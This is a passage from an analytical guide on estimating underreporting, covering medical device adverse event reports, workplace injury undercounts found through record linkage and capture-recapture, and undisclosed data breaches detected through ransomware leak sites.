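Summary reports cause the opposite problem, because one row can stand for dozens of events. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues of all 6,308 summary reports in MAUDE from July 2019 to June 2025, which contained 159,503 events. Manufacturers had marked 694 of the summary reports as ordinary reports, and in 423 they had entered "1" as the number of events. These errors hid 11,902 events from anyone who relied on the coded fields.

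Manufacturers also filed 55% of the summaries after the 30-day deadline, and 57% of the summaries identified no problem with the device or its use. This is worrying because 91% of the events involved devices in the highest-risk class, and companies filed more than twice as many summaries in 2024 as in 2020. Repeating the lateness check requires knowing which deadline applies to each report, since one FDA programme allows quarterly summaries of certain malfunctions.

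### Reports that only the FDA could see

For two decades, a large share of device reports never appeared in MAUDE. In 1997 the FDA began its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, which let manufacturers ask to send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. The agency granted 108 exemptions. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* (2019), Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, defended the idea, saying that the summaries let reviewers concentrate on new and poorly understood risks.

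But the FDA did not publish the summaries, and few people knew of them. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News, now KFF Health News, revealed the scale of the programme. The programme had collected 1.1 million reports since 2016, and even a recent FDA commissioner had not heard of it, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports* (2019). In June the FDA revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and released the old data. KFF Health News counted 5.7 million incidents, while ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* (2019) gave more than six million. KFF Health News counted each report number only once, which may explain the gap.

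The companies had filed these reports, but an outsider would have thought they were missing. For surgical staplers, KFF Health News contrasts 84 reports of harm in MAUDE, the public database, with nearly 10,000 that the FDA had received as summaries. A researcher who compared hospital records with MAUDE would have wrongly accused the manufacturers of hiding almost all of the harm reports. It's worth asking the regulator which companies have exemptions and where their reports go before treating a gap in public data as underreporting.

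The released data also contained 176 deaths. The programme's rules allowed summaries of deaths only for certain older heart valves, and 59 of the deaths did not qualify. KFF Health News found corrections for only eight. The FDA replied that these were 0.001% of all reports and that it normally asked manufacturers about them. A computer could have flagged every one on arrival, because the rules already specified which events were ineligible.

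Summaries filed under the FDA's replacement for the programme appear in MAUDE and cover only malfunctions, not deaths or serious injuries. About 87% of device types were eligible for the replacement in 2019.

### Sudden changes and suspicious clusters

A sharp fall in a company's filings may mean that it has stopped reporting. Suppose a manufacturer usually files 40 reports a month and then files 15. If reports arrived independently at a steady rate, the monthly count would typically vary by about √40, or 6.3, so a drop of 25 would be about four times the usual variation. But device reports often arrive in batches, so real counts vary more than this, and the company's own past months are a better guide to how much its count normally varies.

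Even a fall in reports that chance cannot explain may have an innocent explanation. Sales may have dropped, the company may have fixed the fault, or it may have switched to summaries. The stapler figures show how much a switch to summaries can lower the count. A steady count also does not establish that a company is reporting everything, as the glucose monitor example shows.

Some companies never file. GAO (1989) found that only about 25% of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in a given year. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the rule, because a company with no reports may have had no reportable events.

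A cluster of reports just below a threshold can be a sign that companies are understating their figures to avoid scrutiny. Suppose that factories must report every chemical spill, and spills of 1,000 litres or more trigger an inspection. They report 20 spills of 800 to 899 litres, 33 of 900 to 999, and four of 1,000 to 1,099. If larger spills are slightly rarer, we would expect about 20, 19 and 18. The 14 extra spills just below the threshold match the 14 missing just above it, which suggests that some factories reported spills of over 1,000 litres as slightly smaller than they were.

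This check needs reports from above and below the reporting threshold, so it fails in a regime that collects nothing below it. It is also of limited use in MAUDE, where the boundary between a malfunction and an injury is a matter of judgement. The 30-day deadline is the obvious cutoff to test. An unusual number of reports on days 29 and 30 could mean that companies adjust the date they say they learned of an event, though it would also appear if staff worked to the deadline. The files in Everhart's *Data and Code for "Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers"* (2025) would be a good place to start.

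### Events that produced no report

If a nurse replaces a faulty pump and tells nobody, or a manufacturer receives a complaint and does not pass it on, MAUDE has no report to check for a late date or contradictory description. Analysts can only estimate how many such events there are by asking the people who saw them or looking at other records.

GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about the most significant problems they had had with ten types of device in 1984. The hospitals described nearly 1,200 problems, and 99% had never reached the FDA. Hospitals had reported only 51% to an outside organisation, usually the manufacturer or distributor, and 83% of those reports were oral. When a patient had been injured, hospitals told an outside organisation less than half the time. About 53% of the health professionals surveyed did not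 know that the FDA had a reporting system.

The 99% figure describes the year before the manufacturers' duty took effect, and hospitals had no duty to report for another six years, so it does not estimate today's underreporting. Many of the problems were also minor, and only 9% involved an injury, so the current rules would not require a report of every one. GAO's finding about where the information stopped is more lasting. It predicted that the new duty on manufacturers would help only slightly, because manufacturers could not report problems that hospitals never told them about. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, and manufacturers filed almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the previous four. That fits GAO's prediction, although growth in the number of devices may account for some of the rise.

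Later surveys suggest that hospital staff still leave many events unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled surveys of health professionals and found that 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, while 17% had ever reported one. These percentages count people rather than events and varied widely between surveys, so they can't reliably show what fraction of events is reported.

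An accurate reporting fraction can give misleading results when applied to the wrong kind of event. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR)* cites an estimate by Craig and colleagues that Australians report only about 0.5% of harmful device events. German authorities recorded about 17 device-related deaths a year between 2005 and 2015, and dividing by 0.5% would give more than 3,000 a year. That figure is probably too high, according to the paper, because people report deaths more often than lesser harm.

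GAO recommended that the FDA explore recruiting a representative sample of hospitals to report problems voluntarily. The health department objected that hospitals had been reluctant to join a similar effort in 1980, but GAO saw signs that they had become more willing and thought the sample might cost little more than the existing system. Everhart and colleagues, like Shuren, favour putting each device's unique identifier into insurance claims and electronic health records. Researchers could then look for patients who had implants removed early, even if no one had filed a report.

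## Matching reports to a second record and estimating what both miss

Insurance claims can reveal incidents that a company never reported, because someone usually has a financial reason to file. Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly on American workplace injuries, which can leave two records. One is the employer's OSHA log, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) samples for its annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. The other is the worker's claim for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers medical bills and part of the lost wages. The claims file is a second source, meaning a record of the same kind of event made independently, or nearly independently, of the report.

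Analysts can use record linkage, which matches individual reports to entries in a second source, to find claims with no corresponding report and the employers that should have filed one. They can then use capture-recapture, which estimates how many injuries appear in neither source from the size of the overlap between the two. Capture-recapture yields only a number, so it can't identify the employers involved.

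### Matching the records

The two files rarely share a reliable identifier. In Michigan, 90% of the survey's entries lacked a Social Security number, so Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed By the Current National Surveillance System?*, had to match on names, ages, injury dates and employers. Matching on names can miss a true pair if one clerk writes Robert and another writes Bob, or if a worker marries and changes surname. It can also wrongly link the claims of two men called John Smith.

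Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, linked records from six states. They first accepted pairs that agreed exactly on eight items from a list that included the employer's name and address, the worker's surname and sex, and the date of injury. This step produced 90–95% of their matches. For the rest, software ranked possible pairs by how likely they were to be true matches, and two people judged them.

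The software ranks pairs by comparing how often each item agrees in true matches with how often it agrees by chance. If surnames agree in 90% of true matches and 0.1% of random pairs, agreement is 900 times as likely in a true match. Sex might agree in 98% of true matches and 50% of random pairs, a ratio of only about two. The software assumes that the items are independent and multiplies their ratios. A surname is not enough on its own, because a report compared with 10,000 claims would share a surname with about ten of them by chance.

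If an analyst wrongly pairs records of two different injuries, an unreported injury will appear reported. If she fails to pair two records of the same injury, an employer that reported it will appear not to have. Rosenman and colleagues counted doubtful pairs as matches to avoid exaggerating the undercount. That rule is also fairer to employers if the analyst plans to name them, but an analyst estimating the total should show the results under both strict and loose rules.

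Matching employers can be harder than matching workers. BLS surveys establishments, which are single business locations, while many compensation files list only the firm. If BLS samples one restaurant in a chain of 20, claims from the other 19 will look like missing reports. Boden and Ozonoff therefore gave unmatched claims less weight when only some of a firm's employees worked at sampled locations.

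Washington State has better data. In *Unreported Workers' Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries*, Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016) used unemployment insurance records to identify each sampled employer's workers, and addresses to identify where they worked. They started with strict matching rules and relaxed them gradually, reading the new pairs at each step to check that they were true matches. By the last step they allowed birth dates to differ by almost 20 years if other details agreed, though 75% of their matches had the same or similar-sounding names, identical injury dates, and identical birth dates or ages.

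### Estimating the number in neither file

Suppose that employers report 400 injuries in a year, the compensation system has 500 claims, and 250 injuries are in both files.

| | Claim | No claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer report | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| No employer report | 250 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 500 | Unknown | N |

Employers reported 250 of the 500 injuries that led to claims, or half. If they were equally likely to report injuries that did not lead to claims, they reported half of all injuries, and the total is 800. More generally, if n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two files and m is the number of injuries in both, then

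m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Biologists use it to count wild animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many animals in a second catch have marks. The two files in the example contain 400 + 500 − 250 = 650 different injuries, which leaves 150 of the estimated 800 in neither.

When the overlap is small, the formula tends to overestimate, because an overlap that is too low by chance raises the answer more than one that is too high lowers it. With no overlap it has no answer at all. Chapman's correction fixes most of this:

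N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the files above, the corrected estimate is 799, so the correction hardly matters. But if the files held eight reports and ten claims with two in common, the correction would lower the estimate from 40 to 32. In their South Korean study, *Estimation of Cases of Work-Related Asthma Using Capture-Recapture Methods*, Kwon, Song and Kim (2015) analysed subgroups only if they had at least seven overlapping reports.

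The variance of Chapman's estimate is approximately

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

In the large example, the standard error is about 22, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 757 to 842 for the total. In the small one, the interval runs from about 10 to 55, so its lower end is below the 16 different events already in the files. These intervals account only for chance, and a wrong assumption can shift the estimate much further.

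### When the assumptions fail

The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, that every injury has the same chance of entering a given source, that the matching is correct, and that both sources cover the same closed set of events.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for workplace injuries. Boden and Ozonoff note that the same person may fill in the survey and file the claims, and that an injury the worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely enter either system. Employers also let one system influence the other. In *An update on SOII undercount research activities*, BLS economist Gunter (2016) describes how many employers interviewed in four states used their state's compensation rules to decide what to put in the OSHA log.

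The odds ratio measures this dependence. It is the odds that an injury has a claim if the employer reported it, divided by the odds that it has a claim if the employer did not. Let a be the number of injuries in both files, b the number only in employer reports, c the number only in claims, and d the number in neither. The odds ratio is then (a × d) / (b × c), which means that

d = odds ratio × b × c / a

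In the example, b × c / a is 150 × 250 / 250 = 150. An odds ratio of 1 means independence and gives the original 150 unseen injuries. If the odds ratio is 2, there are 300 unseen injuries out of 950, and employers reported 42% of the total. If it is 0.5, there are 75 out of 725, and they reported 55%. The analyst cannot tell from the two files which odds ratio is right, since calculating it requires d, the number she is trying to find. The best she can do with two sources is to show the results for several plausible odds ratios.

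Sources can look dependent because some injuries are easier to notice. Suppose each source records 90% of 500 severe injuries and 30% of 500 minor ones. Each file will then have 600 entries, with 450 in common, and the formula gives 800 instead of 1,000. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct total of 500 for each. The problem also disappears if one source records every kind of injury at the same rate, as a random sample would.

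This concern is realistic. In *Using Capture-Recapture Analysis to Identify Factors Associated with Differential Reporting*, Boden, Nestoriak and Pierce (2010) use linked data from Wisconsin to show that the survey captures fractures and other acute injuries better than some other conditions. When Boden and Ozonoff adjusted for age, sex, job tenure, industry, size of employer and type of injury, their estimates of the two systems' coverage changed by at most three percentage points. But analysts can adjust only for what the files contain, and neither file records whether a worker was afraid of losing her job.

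Matching errors directly change the estimated total. If the analyst misses 10% of the 250 true matches, the overlap falls to 225 and the estimate rises from 800 to about 889. Adding 25 false matches instead would lower the estimate to about 727.

The set of events is closed if both sources could have recorded every event in it, over the same period and under the same definition. Suppose that 100 of the 500 claims were never reportable and that none of them has an employer report. Removing them lowers the estimated total to 400 × 400 / 250 = 640 and raises the estimated share of injuries that employers reported from 50% to 62.5%. BLS economists Nestoriak and Pierce (2009) warn that leaving such claims in leads researchers to mistake a difference in scope for underreporting, but they acknowledge that it can be hard to tell which claims are in scope.

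### Using three or more sources

A third source makes it possible to estimate the dependence between the other two. Suppose that an analyst also has hospital records and sorts the injuries like this:

| | In hospital records | Not in hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Employer report and claim | 100 | 150 |
| Employer report only | 60 | 90 |
| Claim only | 100 | 150 |
| Neither | 120 | Unknown |

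The employer and claims figures are the same as before, but the hospital records include 120 injuries that appear in neither file. All four counts are known for injuries in the hospital records, so the odds ratio between employer reports and claims is (100 × 120) / (60 × 100) = 2. If the same odds ratio holds outside the hospital records, the unknown count is 2 × 90 × 150 / 150 = 180. The total is then 950, instead of the 800 estimated by assuming that employer reports and claims are independent.

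Log-linear models generalise this. They treat the logarithm of the expected count in each cell as a sum of terms:

log(expected count) = u + u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₁₂ + u₁₃ + u₂₃

Here u₁ applies only to events that source 1 recorded, u₁₂ only to events that both source 1 and source 2 recorded, and so on. The pair terms represent dependence between sources. In the example, u₁₂ is log 2, and the pair terms for the hospitals are zero because the hospitals record 40% of injuries whether or not the other sources recorded them.

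With three sources, the full model has seven terms to fit seven known counts, so it always fits perfectly and the data cannot test it. It would be wrong if, for instance, employer reports and claims were more closely connected for injuries that sent people to hospital. Analysts often compare it with simpler models that leave out some pair terms, and with four or more sources they can include more complex forms of dependence. But models that fit about equally well can give very different estimates of unseen events, so reporting the range is safer than choosing one.

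Chao's lower bound requires less modelling. It uses only f₁, the number of events that appear in exactly one source, and f₂, the number that appear in exactly two. With t sources,

unseen events ≥ ((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If many events turn up once and few turn up twice, the sources are probably missing a lot. In the example, f₁ = 360 and f₂ = 310, which gives a minimum of about 139 unseen injuries, compared with 180 from the fuller calculation. The result is a minimum because some events are harder to notice than others, and the hardest are scarce even among those that turn up once. The bound assumes that the sources are about equally thorough and do not influence each other. Missed matches inflate it, since each can turn one event seen twice into two events seen once, so after careless matching it may exceed the true number of unseen injuries.

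*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* tested these methods on deaths at work in Norway. It compared two-source estimates with the number of deaths researchers had identified in four registers and found no statistically significant difference. Adding a third source did not noticeably change the estimates. These results are encouraging but may not apply to injuries in general, because deaths are hard to hide and easy to match. The four-register count would also omit any death that all four registers missed.

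### Results for American workplaces

Rosenman and colleagues applied the two-source method to injuries and illnesses that kept people in Michigan off work for more than seven days from 1999 to 2001. In an average year, after weighting, the survey had 30,800 cases and the compensation system had about 62,300, with only 13,685 in both. They estimated that another 15,654 were in neither. The survey captured 39% of the cases recorded in at least one source and 32% of the estimated total.

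The estimate of unseen cases depends heavily on how the researchers grouped the data. They calculated it separately for each type of injury and facility and added up the results. Applying the simple formula to the overall counts instead gives about 60,800 unseen cases, nearly four times as many, and lowers the survey's share to 22%. One likely reason is that many facilities had so few injuries that one of the files had none, and the calculation then adds no unseen injuries for that facility.

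Rosenman and colleagues then assumed that the survey missed the same share of all injuries as it did of those that kept people off work. This gave an estimate of 869,034 injuries and illnesses a year in Michigan, about three times the official 281,567. The assumption is hard to defend because earlier checks of employers' records, which they cite, found that employers failed to record injuries with lost workdays two to three times as often as injuries in general. If that was true in Michigan, applying the lost-time figure to every injury overstates the total.

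Boden and Ozonoff used data from 1998 to 2001 on injuries that kept people off work for more than three days, or seven in New Mexico. They first assumed independence, meaning that an injury recorded in one system was no more or less likely to be recorded in the other. On that assumption, they estimated that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries in the six states and the compensation systems missed over 180,000, including about 69,000 that both missed. They then repeated the calculation assuming that the odds of being recorded in one system were 3 or 5 times as high for injuries recorded in the other. The table shows the estimated share of injuries each system captured.

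| State | Survey, independent sources | Survey, odds ratio 5 | Compensation, independent sources | Compensation, odds ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 55% | 52% | 93% | 84% |
| West Virginia | 76% | 71% | 91% | 85% |
| Oregon | 56% | 45% | 77% | 61% |
| Wisconsin | 65% | 53% | 75% | 61% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 37% | 67% | 45% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 53% | 65% | 52% |

Dependence has little effect on the survey's figure in Washington but a large one in New Mexico. Washington's compensation system had claims for nearly all the injuries in the survey, so the estimated number of injuries missing from both files was small and remains modest even when multiplied by five. A nearly complete second source is worth looking for because it makes the result depend less on an odds ratio that nobody can measure.

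A household survey gives some indication of the right odds ratio in Oregon. Respondents' answers implied that 61% of injuries in 2002, and 54% in 2001, led to compensation claims, which Boden and Ozonoff note is close to their estimate of 61% with an odds ratio of 5. But the survey included injuries that caused no lost time, for which people are less likely to claim, so it probably overstates how many injuries both systems miss.

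Boden and Ozonoff call the results that assume independence conservative, meaning that true coverage is probably lower. They are right about the effect of dependence, but missed matches and out-of-scope claims make coverage look lower than it is. Later work from Washington State suggests that these errors were substantial. Wuellner and colleagues found that employers reported 70% of eligible compensation claims to the survey from 2003 to 2011, whereas Boden and Ozonoff's earlier data implied 57%. Wuellner and colleagues attribute the difference largely to better data on employers and locations and stricter rules about which claims were eligible. OSHA also changed its recordkeeping rules in 2002, so reporting itself may have changed.

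Their exclusions show that much of an apparent gap can come from claims outside the survey's scope. They began with 631,148 claims and removed about half because nothing showed that the worker had missed work. They removed another 45,587 because the worker seemed to belong to a location that BLS had not sampled. They dropped 21% of the remaining claims on the state insurance fund because of timing, usually because the worker's absence began after the survey year ended. They ended with 55,745 claims. Some of the exclusions may have been too broad, since employers had reported 45% of the claims in one excluded group.

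Wuellner and colleagues chose not to estimate how many injuries were missing from both files. About 96% of the cases in the BLS survey had a matching claim. Under the Lincoln-Petersen formula, that would imply that 96% of all eligible injuries led to claims. But in a household survey in Washington, only 52% of injured workers had filed one. The household survey also included minor injuries, which explains some of the difference, but an injury that never leads to a claim probably has little chance of reaching the BLS survey either.

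The linked records are more useful for finding where reports are missing. Employers with at least 1,000 workers reported 86% of eligible claims, compared with 61% for those with 11 to 49. State government reported 84%, while information and financial companies reported 48%. Companies that insured themselves also appeared to report less than those that used the state fund (67% against 73%), but Wuellner and colleagues think this was probably because the self-insured companies' claims had poorer location data. A regulator who ranked companies by unmatched claims could therefore punish those whose records were hardest to link.

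### How much of the gap is a difference in definitions

In BLS's first extended reply to its critics, *Examining evidence on whether BLS undercounts workplace injuries and illnesses*, Ruser (2008) noted that estimates of the undercount ranged from 20% to 70% of all cases and left open whether the undercount was significant. Wuellner and colleagues describe a result more favourable to BLS from Oleinick and Zaidman, who found that the survey's total for Minnesota was 86–90% of the number of eligible claims.

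Comparing totals is a weak test, however, because cases found only in the survey can offset claims missing from it. In the example at the start, 400 employer reports against 500 claims would suggest 80% coverage, although employers had reported only half of the claims. Matching individual records avoids this error if the matches are correct and the claims were reportable.

BLS's own research later confirmed that the survey undercounts injuries, according to Gunter, but did not settle by how much. To find out why reports were missing, researchers in Washington asked 103 establishments about 171 claims that had no match in the 2012 survey:

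- For 45% of the claims, the employer's injury log was wrong. Some employers had misunderstood OSHA's rules, and in other cases the information had not reached the person who kept the log.
- For 15%, the employer had made a mistake when answering the survey.
- For 35%, the two systems differed. The injury might not have met OSHA's definition, for example, or the employer had reported it in a form that the researchers failed to match.

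Underreporting therefore accounted for 60% of the gap in this sample, and at least a third of the gap had other causes. If the same proportions held for the 30% of claims that Wuellner and colleagues could not match, about 10.5 of the 30 percentage points would not be underreporting. If all of those claims fell outside the definition, the reporting fraction would rise from 70% to about 78% (70 / 89.5). This is only an illustration, because the researchers chose the sample to collect reasons, not to represent all employers.

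Some injuries that seem unreported were reported but misclassified. OSHA's rules count days away from work by the calendar, but many employers count scheduled shifts. In one test question, an employee cuts his arm on a Friday, his doctor tells him to take two days off, and he returns on Monday as scheduled. Most employers knew that they should record the injury, but many did not classify it as one with days away from work. BLS collects individual details only for injuries with days away, so researchers would find no record to match with a claim even though the employer had reported the injury.

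The survey probably misses more than BLS's defenders once accepted but less than the early linkage studies suggested. The Washington figure of about 70% is the best available estimate for lost-time injuries that led to claims, and a national health survey that Wuellner and colleagues cite also pointed to about 70%. Correcting for differences in definition would raise the figure, and including injuries that never led to claims would lower it. There is too little evidence to say which effect is larger, and reporting varies too much between states to apply Washington's figure to the whole country.

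### Severe injuries and newer estimates

Employers seem to have complied even less with OSHA's separate requirement to report severe injuries within 24 hours. In 2015, the first year of the current rule, they reported 10,388 severe injuries, including 7,636 hospitalisations and 2,644 amputations. OSHA had expected 12,000. According to Business Insurance's *OSHA says injury report tally falls short in first year*, David Michaels, who then led the agency, wrote that "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries went unreported. If half were missing, the true number was nearly 20,800, counting only the states where federal OSHA enforces the rules. Michaels based the estimate partly on states' compensation claims, and it is better read as an informed guess than a measurement.

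Hospital records from Michigan later supported him. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* identifies 2,887 workers hospitalized for severe work injuries or illnesses from 2016 to 2018. Employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 43.6%, to OSHA. Hospitals had reported 2,238, and 611 were in both files. The share that employers reported rose from 42% to 45% over the three years, but the change was small enough that it could be due to chance.

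Even the 43.6% is probably too high, because it leaves out workers whom neither employers nor hospitals reported. The Lincoln-Petersen formula estimates the total at 1,260 × 2,238 / 611, or about 4,615, of which employers reported 27%. Hospitals are a more independent source than compensation claims, since an employer has little influence over what a hospital reports. But the 27% would be too low if the researchers missed matches or if the hospital file included admissions that employers did not have to report. Employers were also confused about the rule, and the researchers discarded 257 of their reports for events such as heart attacks, emergency visits without an overnight stay and admissions more than 24 hours after the injury.

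Workers' compensation records also miss some injuries. *Sociodemographic, Industry and Health Factors Associated With Underutilization of Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Wuellner and Bonauto, 2025) examines which injured workers do not use the insurance. If the workers least likely to claim are also the least likely to tell their employer, they are likely to be missing from both files, and comparing the files will not find them.

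A Swedish study suggests that underreporting is more common among workers in precarious jobs. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* linked 70,063 injuries in a national register with 44,075 in an insurer's records and found 31,189 in both. After adjusting for sex, age and country of birth, the researchers estimated that 13,522 injuries were in neither, so the national register held about 73% of the total. They estimated underreporting at 22.6% among workers in precarious jobs and 15% among those in standard jobs. If precarious workers' injuries are less likely to appear in either record for reasons the adjustment does not cover, the real difference is larger.

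## Finding undisclosed data breaches from ransomware leak sites and other outside evidence

For data breaches, criminals sometimes create the second source. Ransomware groups break into an organisation's network, encrypt its files and demand payment for the key. Many copy the files first and threaten to publish them on leak sites, where the groups name victims and post stolen data. The security company Group-IB counted 4,583 companies on these sites in 2023, up from 2,629 the year before, according to AAP.

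Victims do not choose whether a gang lists them, so the listings are useful for checking whether victims reported their breaches. According to H-ISAC's *Ransomware Data Leak Sites Report* (2025), a bulletin for health organisations, a gang that lists a victim has probably already contacted it and failed to get paid. H-ISAC has seen few deliberately false listings, though gangs sometimes make mistakes.

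A listing on a leak site is good evidence of a break-in but weaker evidence that the victim had to notify anyone, because breach notification laws mostly cover personal data and the gang may have stolen only engineering drawings. A listing may also prompt a company to report, since it can no longer expect the breach to stay secret, so listed companies probably report more often than other victims.

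### From a listing to a missing report

Ransomware gangs take listings down and police seize their sites, so an analyst needs dated copies or a tracking service that keeps them. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) takes its Dutch listings from a service that had recorded more than 12,000 victims of 134 groups in about five years.

The analyst then has to confirm who the victim is and whether the data is real and new. A gang might name a parent company instead of the subsidiary it attacked, or repost files from an older breach, which the dates inside the files may reveal. In *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022) looked for confirmation that attacks involved ransomware in press releases, letters to patients and local news. Attacks on small firms are harder to confirm because these firms may share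 a name with others and get no press coverage.

The next step is to determine which notification law applied. In the United States, this depends on where the affected customers live, so one breach can fall under many states' laws (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017, *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*). At the time of that paper, 39 states exempted companies that had concluded customers were unlikely to be harmed. In the European Union, a company must notify the data protection authority, and also the people affected if the breach threatens their rights and freedoms (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023, *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*).

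Companies may also decide that an attack was not a reportable breach because they cannot prove that anyone took data. *Australia has a cybercrime under-reporting problem* quotes Australia's privacy regulator, which found that several organisations had not reported ransomware attacks because of a "lack of evidence" that the attackers had accessed or copied data. That argument fails if the attackers have posted the company's files.

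The analyst can then search the regulators' registers, where they are public. In 2017, 22 US states required companies to notify the attorney general, but only seven published the letters. Searching for the word "ransomware" is not enough, because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), for example, files these attacks under "hacking or IT incident". *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* therefore looked for ransom demands and the names of known gangs in the descriptions. A supplier's breach may also appear only under the names of its customers.

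A leak-site victim with no breach report on record may still have time to file one. The Canadian company Altus Group, one of the Hive gang's first victims, appeared on the gang's leak site 32 days after the attack, according to Group-IB. Under a 60-day rule like the one for American healthcare, such a company could have had another four weeks to report. Companies notified people an average of 44 days after discovering a breach and 102 days after it occurred, according to Bisogni and colleagues' study of letters that four states published in 2014. The gap between attack and report has lengthened significantly since 2017, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*. An analyst should therefore repeat the search some months later before calling a report missing.

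Suppose gangs list 200 American clinics in a year. The analyst removes 30 listings as duplicates, old data or mistaken identities. Another 55 breaches would not appear in the public register even if the clinics had complied, mostly because they affected fewer than 500 patients. The reporting deadline has not passed in 15 cases. Of the remaining 100 breaches, 70 are in the register, so 30 reports appear to be missing and the reporting fraction is 70%. Dividing 70 by the original 200 listings would have given 35%.

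### Ransomware attacks on American healthcare

Neprash and colleagues compared ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers with the HHS register. They started from a commercial database that collects breaches from news sites, official registers and dark web forums, and found 374 attacks between 2016 and 2021. The HHS register had no entry for 84 of them, or 22.5%.

Some of those 84 providers may have complied with the law. HHS does not publish breaches that affect fewer than 500 people, and a provider does not have to report an attack if it can show a low probability that the attackers compromised patient data. Neprash and colleagues suspect that some providers were unsure whether they had to report attacks that encrypted data without removing it.

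But the 22.5% could also be too low, because the HHS register was one of the commercial database's sources. Attacks known only from the register have all been reported, so they can't be used to measure how often providers fail to report. If 100 of the 290 reported attacks were of this kind, the other sources would have identified 274 attacks, and the 84 without a register entry would be 31% of them. Anyone repeating the study should record where each attack first came to light and exclude those known only from the register.

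Late reporting was more common than not reporting at all. Providers reported 203 of the 290 attacks (70%) more than 60 days after they happened. The legal deadline runs from discovery, so some of these reports may have been on time, but victims usually notice ransomware when it locks their files. The share of all attacks that providers reported late rose from 40% in 2016 to 58% in 2021.

### Notifications that the public never sees

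Bisogni and colleagues estimated how many breaches stay out of public view because state laws differ. They modelled the number of breaches per company in each state and sector, using 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 that a nonprofit had compiled from public sources. The number of known breaches was 43% higher in states where the attorney general published notification letters, 34% higher where companies also had to tell credit agencies, and 21% lower in states that exempted breaches unlikely to cause harm.

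They then used the model to predict how many breaches would have been public in 2015 if every state had published letters, required notice to credit agencies and dropped the exemption. The model predicted 1,264, compared with the 781 that were known.

Most of the difference of 483 consists of breaches that companies disclosed to customers or officials but that never became public. The rest are breaches that the exemption allowed companies not to disclose. The estimate excludes breaches that companies never detected or illegally hid, so the 483 is not a count of reports that companies illegally failed to file.

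The estimate also assumes that companies in the same sector are equally likely to suffer a breach in every state. If states with many breaches were more likely to pass strict laws, the estimated effect of the laws would include some of the difference in breach rates. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for publishing letters that runs from a 7% to a 93% increase. Still, the study is a good reason to check whether a state publishes its letters before accusing a company there of failing to disclose a breach.

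### Attacks that public companies withheld

Customers, card companies and the hackers themselves can also reveal breaches. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, used such discoveries to study which attacks companies hide. They collected 276 attacks on 156 publicly traded American companies between 2010 and 2015 and sorted them into three groups:

- In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
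- In 47 cases the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when an outsider discovered it.
- In 86 cases an outsider discovered the attack and the company treated it as immaterial, which would mean that it had no duty to tell investors.

In the month after the news, share prices fell by an average of 0.7% when the company had disclosed the attack and 3.6% when it had withheld it. The researchers conclude that companies withhold the more severe attacks. An analyst could therefore be badly wrong to assume that unreported data breaches are mostly minor, even though severe events are usually more likely to be reported for workplace injuries and medical devices.

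The difference in share prices may have other causes. Investors may have punished the concealment as well as the attack, though Amir and colleagues tried to control for this. Outsiders are also more likely to discover a large attack, because stolen card numbers lead to fraud that banks notice. Small attacks that companies successfully hid would then be missing from the sample, making the withheld attacks look worse than they were. The withheld attacks also scored higher on a separate severity index based on the data stolen, but only slightly (4.9 against 4.3 out of 10).

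It is easy to misread the study's most quoted figure, 40%, as the share of attacks that companies hide. It is an estimate of how strongly investors must already suspect an attack before managers will disclose one. In the model behind it, investors who hear nothing lower the share price a little in case the company is hiding something. The reduction equals the probability that it is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. Managers disclose an attack only if the damage is smaller than that reduction. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the largest loss that managers will disclose, the largest is twice the average, so

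threshold = 2 × 0.72% / 3.56% = 40%

This figure is rough because the 0.72% fall after disclosed attacks was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The sample also does not show what share of attacks companies hide. The 47 withheld attacks are a quarter of the 190 that companies did not call immaterial, but neither number includes withheld attacks that nobody discovered.

The study is more useful for deciding where to look. Companies that withheld news of attacks had fewer stock analysts following them (10 on average, compared with 14) and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that the real reason for silence is probably the lawsuits that almost automatically follow disclosure.

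### The FBI's list of Hive victims

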